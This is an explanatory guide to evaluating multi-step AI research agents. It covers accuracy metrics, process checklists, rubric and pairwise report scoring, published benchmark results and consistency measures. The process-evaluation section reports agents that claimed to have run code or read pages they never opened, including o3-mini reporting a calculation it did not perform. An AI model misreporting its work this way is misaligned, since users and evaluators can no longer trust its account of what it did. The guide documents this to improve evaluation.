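# How to evaluate AI agents on multi-step research and analysis tasks

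## What is a research agent, and what does an accuracy score leave out?

A research agent is a language model that plans, searches, reads and analyses over many steps, then returns an answer or a report. OpenAI, Google and several Chinese laboratories offer them publicly, often under the name "deep research", and people use them for market scans, legal questions and reviews of scientific literature. Developers usually compare these agents by accuracy, the share of test questions for which the agent's final answer is correct. Accuracy is easy to compute, but it leaves out much of what a reader needs to know before relying on the work.

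A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a search request in the agreed format, the harness sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The harness also supplies the instructions, stores notes and ends the attempt when it reaches a limit on time or money. A test score therefore describes the model and harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, notes in its definitions.

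### How the loop works

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. A fetch returns the text of one page. After each action, the model reads everything gathered so far and picks the next action. When it picks "stop", it writes its answer. Agents in practical use often have other tools, such as a code interpreter for calculations or a reader for spreadsheets and images, but they follow the same loop.

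*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test question that illustrates the loop: how many points in total did Formula One drivers older than 28 score at the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen said "leave me alone, I know what I'm doing!"? The agent searches for the quotation, opens a page about it and notes that the race was the 2012 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix. It then looks up the season's calendar and finds that the United States Grand Prix came next. It gets the ten drivers who scored points from the results page and checks their dates of birth. Five were older than 28: Fernando Alonso with 15 points, Felipe Massa with 12, Jenson Button with 10, Räikkönen with 8 and Bruno Senna with 1. The agent adds these up, stops and answers 46. If it had picked the wrong race at the start, its answer would have been wrong even if every later step had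 been correct.

Knowing when to stop searching is hard because the results don't show whether the search is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, describes the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "it does not exist".

The Formula One question has one short answer that takes several steps to find, and Yu and colleagues call this kind of task deep search. They reserve the term deep research for writing a report from many sources, where the agent has to reconcile conflicting documents and organise what it found. There is no single correct report, so graders mark it against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Analysing a dataset is a third kind of task. One task in *DeepSearchQA* asks for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of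 at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Finding the data is easier than analysing it. The agent has to apply three filters correctly and drop any country without an immunisation figure for that year, even if it could make a plausible guess. An agent that does well at one kind of task may do badly at another, and Yu and colleagues catalogue different errors for deep search and deep research.

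### Marking an answer

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking them. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and its trajectory is the full record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The reference answer is the one the benchmark's makers fixed in advance, in this case 46. A grader compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer and marks the run right or wrong.

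Many research questions have a list as their answer, and a list can be partly right. Precision is the share of the agent's items that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent found. If S is the set of items the agent returned and G is the reference set, then

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S| and recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|.

An agent could get perfect recall by naming every driver on the grid, or perfect precision by naming only the one it was sure of. Gupta and colleagues therefore rank agents mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which drops sharply when either is low. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

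Suppose an agent gets some drivers' ages wrong in the Formula One question. It leaves out Räikkönen and includes Romain Grosjean, who was 26 and scored 6 points, and Pastor Maldonado, who was 27 and scored 2. Four of the six names on its list are correct, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. It found four of the five correct drivers, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and the F1 score is 0.73. Its total is still 46, because the two extra drivers scored eight points between them, the same as Räikkönen. A grader that checks only the total would mark this run as correct.

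### Two agents with the same score

In another invented example, agents A and B each answer the same 100 questions twice and get 80 right each time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first pass | 80 | 80 |
| Correct answers that the cited source supports, first pass | 76 | 48 |
| Correct answers, second pass | 80 | 80 |
| Questions correct on both passes | 80 | 64 |
| Cost of one pass | $200 | $50 |

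The two agents tie on accuracy, but 32 of B's 80 correct answers cite sources that do not support them, and a reader who checks the citations cannot tell those answers from B's wrong ones. The agents also fail differently. A misses the same twenty questions each time, while B misses sixteen questions on the second pass that it got right on the first, and correctly answers sixteen that it had missed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

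The better agent depends on the use. A user might discover that all of A's failures involve scanned documents and stop giving it those documents. Repetition can reduce B's errors. If its passes are independent, three of them will produce at least two correct answers on about 90 of the 100 questions, for a total of $150. However, repetition would not fix the missing support in B's sources.

### The case for evaluating the process

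Gritta and colleagues argue that scoring outcomes alone conceals risky behaviour, and that in fields such as medicine, finance and law an evaluation must also cover how the agent reached its answer. In the trajectories they inspected, some agents skipped steps, taking an answer from a paper's abstract without opening the paper or from a caption without analysing the image. Some claimed to have run code or read a website when they had not. Others recalled outdated facts from training when they should have looked up the current ones. Any of these runs can still end in a correct answer, and an accuracy score then counts it as a success. Gritta and colleagues worry that the same habits will cause errors later, for instance when a fact the agent recalls from memory has changed, and that nobody will be able to tell which step failed.

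Their remedy is a compliance checklist, which benchmark makers write alongside each question and its reference answer. The checklist for the Formula One question has twelve yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent obtained the 2012 calendar with a tool, named the five right drivers and used a code interpreter for the sum. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the agent, reads the whole trajectory and answers each item. The compliance score is the percentage of "yes" answers, and a weighted version penalises omitting high-risk steps more heavily.

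Three OpenAI models from 2025 were scored this way on the Formula One question. GPT-4.1 answered correctly and scored 84 on the weighted version, losing points only because it did the addition without the code interpreter. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong because it selected the wrong drivers. o3-mini scored 25. It never checked the calendar, took the 2013 Australian Grand Prix to be the next race, and reported running code for the sum without doing so. Accuracy gives GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini the same score, although GPT-4.1-mini did nearly all of the work properly and o3-mini made much of it up.

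The wider results show the same pattern. On fifteen questions from GAIA, a public benchmark for general assistants, o3-mini answered 40% correctly and had a weighted compliance score of 44, while GPT-4.1-mini answered 33% correctly and scored 70 on compliance. The accuracy gap is a single question, and the whole study covers only twenty tasks, so it shows that accuracy and compliance can diverge but not how often they do.

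Larger counts exist for customer-service agents, whose instructions spell out what they may do. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs that a benchmark of simulated airline and retail service had marked as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model and the setting, contained a violation such as a broken policy or a misreported fact. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar check in which 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score broke at least one procedural rule. But the most common breach across that study's trajectories was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which need not affect the result. These rates depend heavily on what the rules forbid.

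Reliance on memory is easier to measure in research tasks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took away all tools and found that one model, given four attempts at each question, could still answer 44.5% of BrowseComp, a well-known test of web search. When agents had a search tool, more than half of their queries followed up the model's own guesses rather than leads from retrieved pages. But memory does not explain every success. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions for which some agents had retrieved the key evidence and others had not. Agents that had retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that had not. *DeepStress* (2026) fed agents false documents and found that they still answered many questions correctly on an older benchmark, HotpotQA, but almost none on a harder one. How far a score reflects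 memory varies from test to test, and readers cannot tell from the score alone.

### The case for grading outcomes

People use research agents to get correct answers, and there is usually more than one way to reach them. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. It found such tests "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, and it recommends grading the agent's output instead of its path. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, gives similar advice for complex tasks. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same objection to evaluators that compare a trajectory with a single reference path. Gupta and colleagues deliberately score only the final list so that developers can build their agents in different ways.

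The Formula One checklist is open to this criticism. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding 15, 12, 10, 8 and 1 without a code interpreter, even though it added them correctly. An agent that found one page listing both the results and the drivers' ages would fail several items but be no less reliable. Gritta and colleagues acknowledge that writing precise items that still allow flexible routes is "a tricky balancing act".

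Two studies suggest that a process score adds little once the outcome is known. *MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) scored 13 deep research systems on both process and outcome and found a correlation of 0.88, so a ranking by process largely repeats the ranking by outcome. (The team's own system came first.) *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,255 trajectories of agents that wrote tests for buggy software. LLM judges rated each trajectory, and the study measured whether the ratings helped predict if the agent's test was really sound, once the result of a visible check and the cost of the run were known. Ratings from four smaller judges added nothing measurable. Ratings from a larger one improved the prediction by 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and simple counts, such as the number of files the agent read, recovered most of that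 gain. These were coding tasks and modest open models, so a stronger judge might add more.

Neither study shows that evaluators can ignore the process. In *MiroEval*, the best system scored only 63 out of 100 on whether the conclusions in its reports could be traced to its recorded research, and most scored below 55. The high correlation does not reveal this weakness. In the coding study, 722 of the agents' tests passed the visible check by failing on the buggy code, as they should, but only 28.8% of those proved sound under stricter conditions. Evaluators also need to look at trajectories to check that outcome scores are right. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher found this and other faults and the team switched to a less restrictive harness.

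The objection applies most strongly to prescribing a sequence of steps. It applies much less to checking whether the agent opened the page it cites or ran the code whose output it reports, and Anthropic's own advice for research agents includes checking that retrieved sources support the claims. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks a research agent a question has no reference answer and can judge the report only by its evidence, so for that reader the evidence is part of the outcome.

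### What to examine beyond accuracy

An evaluation of a research agent has to examine seven further things:

- Repeated runs and reworded tasks show whether the agent's results are stable or partly luck.
- The agent's access to data, including any chance to find the test's own answers online, determines what the test measures.
- The way the agent splits a task into steps matters because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.
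- Retrieval needs a separate measurement, since an agent may write well about the documents it found and still have missed the important ones.
- Each claim in a report should lead back to a passage or a piece of data that supports it.
- Limits on tokens, tool calls, time and money belong beside every score, because a larger budget can buy a better result.
- People have to check a sample of the work and of the automatic grades, since an LLM judge can be wrong as well.

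## How can a long report with no single right answer be scored?

Benchmark makers have four main ways to score a report with no single reference answer. They can compare the report with another report on the same question, mark it against a rubric, use a program to check facts they know in advance, or ask a judge which of two reports is better. Many benchmarks combine these methods.

### Comparison with a reference report

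Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set agents 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. (FutureSearch runs a different benchmark with almost the same name, which Epoch AI describes as scoring answers by precision, recall, F1 or simply right or wrong.) Their scoring method, RACE, leaves most of the work to an LLM judge:

1. The judge reads the task and sets a weight for each of four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights.
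2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria that suit the task and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the agent's report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
4. A program combines these scores into one total for each report and compares the totals.

If W is the weight of a dimension d, w the weight of a criterion k within it and s the report's score on that criterion, then

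S(report) = Σ_d W_d × Σ_k w_{d,k} × s_{d,k}

final score = 100 × S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference)).

A report that matches the reference therefore gets 50. If the reference earns 8 out of 10 and the report earns 6, the final score is 6/(6 + 8), or 43. A perfect 10 would get only 56. A report with a final score of 40 earned about two-thirds as much as the reference. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that read one report at a time gave nearly everything a high mark.

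In the 2025 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research led with 48.9, followed by OpenAI's agent with 47.0, Perplexity's with 42.3 and Grok's with 40.2. But Gemini Deep Research had also generated the reference reports, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison may favour reports that resemble the reference, whatever their quality. *AgentDisCo* (2026) has a stronger form of the same weakness, because it introduced new tasks with its own agent's reports as the references.

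### Rubrics written by experts

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that this approach is circular because models write both the criteria and the reference reports. They use no reference reports. People spent more than 2,800 hours writing their 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria (20 to 43 per prompt) without help from a language model.

Three people worked on each prompt. The first drafted it along with its criteria, the second sent back comments until both were good enough, and the third independently reviewed the result. In one example, a rough question about whether social media is good or bad for us became a request to weigh its benefits and harms in several areas of society, with evidence for each. An early criterion required only that the answer cover different topics, such as politics, while the final version required at least five areas, such as mental health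 and the economy. Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong scientific or technical background who knew the topic but didn't necessarily specialize in it.

The criteria cover what the prompt asks for, what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, synthesis across sources, references, clarity, and whether the agent followed instructions. Each has a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks an essential requirement, or a serious fault if it is negative, and smaller weights mark desirable extras and minor faults. An LLM judge decides whether the report meets each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). If w is the weight of a criterion and m the judge's mark, then

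score = Σ (w × m) / Σ (positive w).

For the social media prompt, for example, a report earns 5 points for naming at least five areas and 3 for mentioning a policy response, and loses 4 for making blanket claims about mental health without citations. A report that names five areas, mentions no policy response and partly has the fault loses half of the 4 points. Out of a maximum of 8, it scores (5 + 0 − 2)/8, or 37.5%, on these three criteria. Under two-level marking, "partly" counts as "not at all", so the report loses no points for the fault and its score rises to 62.5%.

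With three-level marking, Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's agent 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Each scored six to eight points lower with two-level marking, which is stricter. But two-level marking is easier to apply consistently, and LLM judges agreed with human markers much more often when they used it.

Sharma and colleagues also label every task on three axes of complexity. Conceptual breadth is the number of subjects or sources the agent has to combine, from one to more than five. Logical nesting is the number of steps that depend on earlier ones, from one to four or more. Exploration is how much the prompt leaves open. A request to summarise a paper's methods leaves little open, whereas someone who asks about changing careers hasn't said what matters to them. All three agents scored lower as nesting increased. Gemini's average fell from 71.9 on the shallowest tasks to 66.1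 on the deepest, and Perplexity's fell from 59.3 to 55.9. Scores changed less regularly along the other two axes, and Perplexity did slightly better on open prompts than on precise ones.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a town asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and a grader scores two reports against five criteria, using a three-level scale and two sets of weights.

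| Criterion | Report A | Report B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares purchase and running costs | yes | yes | +5 | +5 |
| Describes at least four towns that switched | yes | partly | +4 | +2 |
| Covers charging, depots and staff training | yes | no | +3 | +2 |
| Shows which assumption would change the conclusion | no | yes | +2 | +5 |
| Gives cost figures without a source | yes | no | −2 | −4 |

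The positive weights add up to 14 in each set. With the first set, A scores (5 + 4 + 3 − 2)/14, or 71%, and B scores (5 + 2 + 2)/14, or 64%. With the second set, A drops to 5/14, or 36%, and B rises to 11/14, or 79%. The first set suits an official who wants an overview of the options, and the second suits a council that is about to vote. If the grader ignores the weights and counts "partly" as "no", the reports tie, because each gets three of the five criteria right.

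Weights matter less in an average over many tasks. When Du and colleagues removed all the weights from RACE, its choice of the better report in a pair matched the experts' choice 71.1% of the time, down from 71.3%.

### Checking known facts by program

A program can check a number in a report only if the benchmark makers already know the right one. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) meets this condition by supplying the source documents. Each of its 70 management-consulting tasks has two to four input files and an average of 15 task-specific pass-or-fail checks, called verifiers. The files also contain deliberate traps, such as tables in different units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. An agent that takes the first plausible number, or averages figures without weighting them, gets a believable but wrong answer.

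Verifiers can't tell whether the advice is any good, so former consultants also marked each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data, reasoning, relevance, execution and format. A second expert then reviewed the marks and recomputed the most important checks. If V is the percentage of verifiers passed and r is the average of the five marks, then

score = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × 100 × r/3,

except that a zero on any of the five criteria makes the whole score zero. Asthana and colleagues call a report acceptable if it passes at least 80% of its verifiers, averages at least 2.5 and has no zeros.

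OpenAI's o3-deep-research met this standard on 15.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search and Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research each met it on 12.9%, but o3's lead is too small to be meaningful. On 45 of the 70 tasks, no agent produced an acceptable report. The average scores are much further apart, at 61.4 for o3, 52.6 for Gemini and 38.5 for Claude, partly because of the rule about zeros. Claude received at least one zero on 41% of its reports, most often for data. Without the rule, its average would be 50.2 and Gemini's would be 57.2, while o3's would hardly change. Changing how the verifiers were weighted against the expert marks moved the averages by less than 1.5 points.

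### DEER, LiveResearchBench and DRACO

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, question whether criteria that change from task to task can reveal an agent's general strengths and weaknesses. They score every report on the same 101 items, which a panel of experts developed from 80 existing standards in 20 fields. A common rubric can't list the facts that belong in each report, so specialists also wrote guidance on what each task requires. An LLM judge uses this guidance to score every item from 1 to 10, while a separate program checks claims against their sources. For the 50 tasks, specialists took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions, and rewrote them as requests for reports. GPT-5.2 with web search had the highest average score, 6.62, just ahead of OpenAI's dedicated research agent with 6.50.

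In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) first asked LLM judges for a single score from 0 to 10. Once a judge had classed a report as good overall, it rarely checked closely enough to find the errors. They now use different methods for different qualities. Judges answer a checklist on coverage and presentation, count errors in consistency and citation placement, and compare reports in pairs for depth of analysis. GPT-5 drafts the coverage checklists and experts review them. For a task on the US market for enterprise AI services, one of the nine items is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. A report could satisfy that item with the wrong number, so Wang and colleagues check the accuracy of citations separately.

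Perplexity took the tasks for *DRACO* (2026) from its own users. Its researchers sampled 1,000 requests where users had reacted badly to an answer, used a model to remove personal details and make the requests more specific, and kept 100. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the rubrics. Each rubric has 39 criteria on average, about half of them on factual accuracy. Weights range from +20 to −500 for dangerous medical advice, so one serious fault can cancel all the points a report earns.

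Perplexity's agent scored highest, with 70.5%, when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 with its own search and code tools scored 59.8%, Gemini Deep Research 59.0% and OpenAI's o3-based agent 52.1%. All seven systems rank in the same order when the criteria are weighted equally.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who wrote the criteria | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues) | 100 | The LLM judge, for each task | Research agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Grok; 12 models with search |
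| *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma and colleagues) | 101 | Experts, for each task | Research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity |
| *DEER* (Han and colleagues) | 50 | Experts, one rubric for all tasks | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in several set-ups; OpenAI's research agent; WebThinker |
| *LiveResearchBench* (Wang and colleagues) | 100 | GPT-5, with expert review | 17 systems, some with one agent and some with several |
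| *DRACO* | 100 | Experts, with help from a model | Research agents from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with tools |
| Consulting tasks (Asthana and colleagues) | 70 | Experts, for each task, plus five general criteria | o3-deep-research, Claude Opus 4.6 with search, Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research |

### Comparing reports in pairs

Two reports can meet the requirements of a task and still differ in how useful they are. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, give the example of a report on Japan's elderly consumers. A rubric can check whether a spending estimate states its assumptions, but an evaluator has to compare the reports to decide whether long-term demand scenarios are more useful than an analysis of different consumer groups.

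They use 776 rubric items for the first kind of question and 323 guidelines for the second, across 40 tasks from earlier benchmarks. The judge compares every pair of reports twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges can favour a report for its position. A statistical model then turns the preferences into scores. In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model, each report has a strength s, and report i beats report j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j). The program finds the strengths that best fit the observed results. Wu and colleagues use an extension that also accounts for ties and for how clear each preference was. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since nine agents produce 36 pairs on every task.

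### Current standings

In the *CompareDR* ranking of November 2026, ChatGPT Deep Research, running on GPT-6, leads with 83.1 out of 100. LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, follows with 82.6, and Kimi Researcher is third with 78.9. Claude Research, running on Claude Opus 5, is fourth with 66.9. Gemini Deep Research is eighth of nine with 51.2, although it led *DeepResearch Bench* and *ResearchRubrics* in their original tests. In this ranking, it ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's lighter models.

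Scores on the older benchmarks have risen. In September, Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 79.8% for the company's agent on *ResearchRubrics*, 5.6 points above the best of the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On *DeepResearch Bench*, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, Meituan's agent scored 55.3 and led the best of those three companies' agents by only 0.3 points.

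Steel.dev, which collects published results, listed Claude Mythos 5 at the top of *DRACO* in June 2026 with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test itself with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, so the figure isn't comparable with Perplexity's original results. Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the judge. The same Perplexity agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2.

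### Do rubrics reward coverage over insight?

Rubrics work best for things that someone can list in advance. A grader can easily check whether a report names five areas of society, but will struggle to credit a good argument that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. Even in *CompareDR*, 669 of the 1,099 criteria concern whether a report covers what the task asks for. An agent may therefore gain more points by adding a section than by thinking harder about the existing ones.

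An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this objection. They made a better, a worse and an equivalent version of each of 40 reports, and human reviewers confirmed these labels. Rubric scoring alone detected 6 of the 40 improvements, RACE detected 12, and rubrics combined with pairwise comparison detected 32. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used the same reports to decide how much a score had to change to count, and they set this threshold about twice as high for rubric scoring as for the combined method. Rubric scoring was also the best at recognising equivalent versions, and the combined method missed more than half of the worse versions.

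Rubrics can still include criteria for analysis, and agents lose many of their points on them. Sharma and colleagues attribute 45–50% of all failures to two kinds of criteria, unstated requirements and synthesis across sources. *DEER* scores evidence and reasoning separately. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's two evidence scores rose from 2.3 to 6.9 and from 4.2 to 7.6. But its score for analytical soundness fell from 5.7 to 5.1, a decline that a rubric measuring only coverage would not have shown.

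Such criteria are harder to mark consistently. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria for critical analysis, about twice as often as on criteria for listing items or going into detail. This is a good reason to use rubrics for requirements and pairwise comparison for analysis, as Wang et al. and Wu et al. do.

### Do rubrics written by models import their errors?

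A model that would wrongly leave a side effect out of a medical report will also leave it out of the rubric. A judge that uses the rubric will then give full marks to a report with the same gap. Han and colleagues raise this concern about RACE, where nobody reviews the criteria that the judge writes. Sharma and colleagues add that expert review may not be enough, because reviewers tend to accept the draft rubric they are given.

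They also had a language model expand the human-written rubrics with qualifications and examples. Agreement between an LLM judge and human markers on Gemini's reports then fell from 0.76 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Short examples written by people raised agreement slightly. The experiment tested only automatic rewriting, so it doesn't show that a model's draft is still harmful after experts have corrected it.

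One argument for model drafts is that they save time. Sharma and colleagues needed more than an hour of work per criterion, including the work on prompts. For *DRACO*, a specialist working with a model drafted a whole rubric in 45 to 60 minutes, before the reviews. There is also some evidence that model-written criteria can be useful. Du and colleagues found that RACE matched expert preferences 71.3% of the time with criteria written for each task, compared with 68.3% when every task had the same criteria. None of these studies compares fully human rubrics with reviewed model drafts on the same tasks, so they don't settle which approach is better.

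### Do developers do better on their own benchmarks?

Perplexity published *DRACO* and came first on it, as the MiroMind team did with *MiroEval*. Several of the researchers behind *CompareDR* work for Meituan, whose agent came second. A developer can gain an advantage without cheating, because it chooses tasks like those its own users bring and knows what the rubric's writers look for. Perplexity also benefited from the choice of systems compared in *DRACO*. Its agent ran on a model from 2026, while OpenAI's agent dated from June 2025. Anthropic offered no research agent that outside programs could call, so the researchers tested its models with ordinary search and code tools.

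Some features of *DRACO* put Perplexity at a disadvantage. The tasks came from requests where its users had been unhappy with an answer. The specialists also had to revise the task or the rubric whenever Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on a draft rubric, which happened for about 45% of tasks. Perplexity still ranked first with all three judges, although its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was 10.7 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company's agent doesn't always come first on the company's own benchmark. On Meituan's in-house test, ChatGPT's agent beat Meituan's own LongCat by about half a point.

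Perplexity ranked lower on other teams' benchmarks, coming last of three agents on *ResearchRubrics* and third of four on *DeepResearch Bench*. Those tests used earlier versions of its agent, so we can't tell from them how much of its lead on *DRACO* came from a better product and how much from the choice of tasks. A fairer test would run the current versions on tasks and rubrics from a team with no agent in the comparison, as *ResearchRubrics* did.

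## How much do results change when a task is repeated or varied?

A score from one run per task doesn't show whether the agent would get the same result again. Evaluators can test consistency by running the agent again on an identical prompt, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, setting a different task of the same kind, or asking the agent to revise its work. An agent that is consistent in one of these tests may not be in another.

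Results differ between identical reruns partly because a language model generates each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model should always generate the most likely word. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on a set of coding tasks and found that scores still varied at temperature zero, sometimes by more than at the ordinary setting. Rabanser and colleagues say the causes include rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load. A small early difference can lead an agent to open a different page, and everything it reads afterwards may differ too.

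### Three measures of consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each run, its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, while its chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5) is 0.8^5, or 32.8%. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) notes that pass@k suits programming, where one working program is enough and tests can identify it. Someone with five conflicting answers to a research question usually has no such test, so pass^k is closer to what they need.

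Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency. If T is the number of tasks and p_t the share of runs that succeed on task t, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ_t (2p_t − 1)².

This published formula corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

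Agents A and B from the invented example in the first section both scored 80%. If A always gets the same 80 questions right and B has an 80% chance on every question, the measures separate them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Five runs per task tend to overstate consistency. B will get some questions right all five times by chance, and those questions will score 1. Its expected score from five runs is about 0.49, but its true score is 0.36. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect outcome consistency score, so the score means little without accuracy reported beside it.

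Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for every model. The study's overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents judge their own chances of success, hardly improved on GAIA across models released over 24 months. Agents took similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

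### Stable averages, unstable answers

An agent's average success rate can stay steady while its results on individual problems change. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, each of two agents attempted the same 80 problems three times, with new random noise each time. Their overall success rate was 22% on first attempts and 20% on later ones. But later attempts succeeded in 49 of the 70 cases (70%) where the agent's first attempt had succeeded, and in 16 of the 250 (6%) where it had failed.

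*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, repeated its full evaluation three times for two models. Their average scores had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points, and the order of the models never changed. When the same LLM judge rescored the same trajectories, the scores varied by about as much, so some of agents' apparent inconsistency may come from the judge.

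A standard deviation of one point is small when comparing agents whose average scores are ten points apart, but large when they are one point apart. Even a stable average gives little assurance to someone who asks a single question, because the agent's answer to that question may still change from run to run.

### Reworded prompts and new tasks

To test how rewording affects results, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9. Models differed widely on this measure, although most performed well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail. The ratio stays at 1 if gains on some tasks offset losses on others, as they did between agent B's two passes in the first section. Some answers would also have changed without any rewording,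 so an evaluator needs to rerun the original tasks unchanged for comparison.

Repeating the same questions doesn't show how an agent will do on new ones. Agent A scores exactly 80 every time on its 100 questions, but on fresh sets of 100 questions from the same large pool, its score would vary with a standard deviation of four points, as much as Agent B's does. More runs reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen.

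In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested the effect of changing the task. Coding agents improved a program that predicts which American flights will leave late, checking their progress on flights from 2006. The finished programs did much better than the original on other flights from 2006, but the improvement was only a third as large on flights from 2007.

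### Ten reports on one question

Long reports need a different measure of consistency. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) asked Google's Deep Research the same open-ended cybersecurity question ten times in April 2026. They used language models to list the named things in each report, such as organisations, hacking groups and products, and to merge different names for the same thing. They also listed the web addresses each report cited.

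They compared every pair of reports with the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The median Jaccard score across the 45 pairs of reports was 0.12. A typical report contained 162 names. If two such reports shared 35, they would contain 162 + 162 − 35 = 289 different names between them, for a score of 35/289, or 0.12. A reader of one report would have seen about a fifth of the names in the other.

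The reports' sources overlapped far less, with a median score of just over 0.01. Two reports that each cited 79 addresses, the typical number, and had two in common would score 2/156, or 0.013.

Agreement between reports was highest for hacking groups and for countries and other political actors, where there are relatively few well-known names. It was close to zero for security products and techniques, where there are many to choose from. The tenth report still added new names in most categories, so ten runs hadn't found everything the system could find.

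The study covered only one system and one prompt, and low overlap doesn't mean that any report was wrong. Different addresses can lead to the same information, and Pykälä and Kaski did not compare the reports' conclusions. They also couldn't separate differences in searching from differences in writing. Still, the low overlap is a reason not to treat one such report as a complete survey of a subject. Inconsistent searches are a serious fault in a systematic review, which has to find every relevant study.

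### Revising a report

Users often ask for changes after reading a first draft. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how five research agents handle such requests. They marked each first draft against an expert rubric, and a language model turned one unmet criterion into a request a user might make. In other trials, the agent received either a request about formatting only or a general instruction to reflect on its report and revise it.

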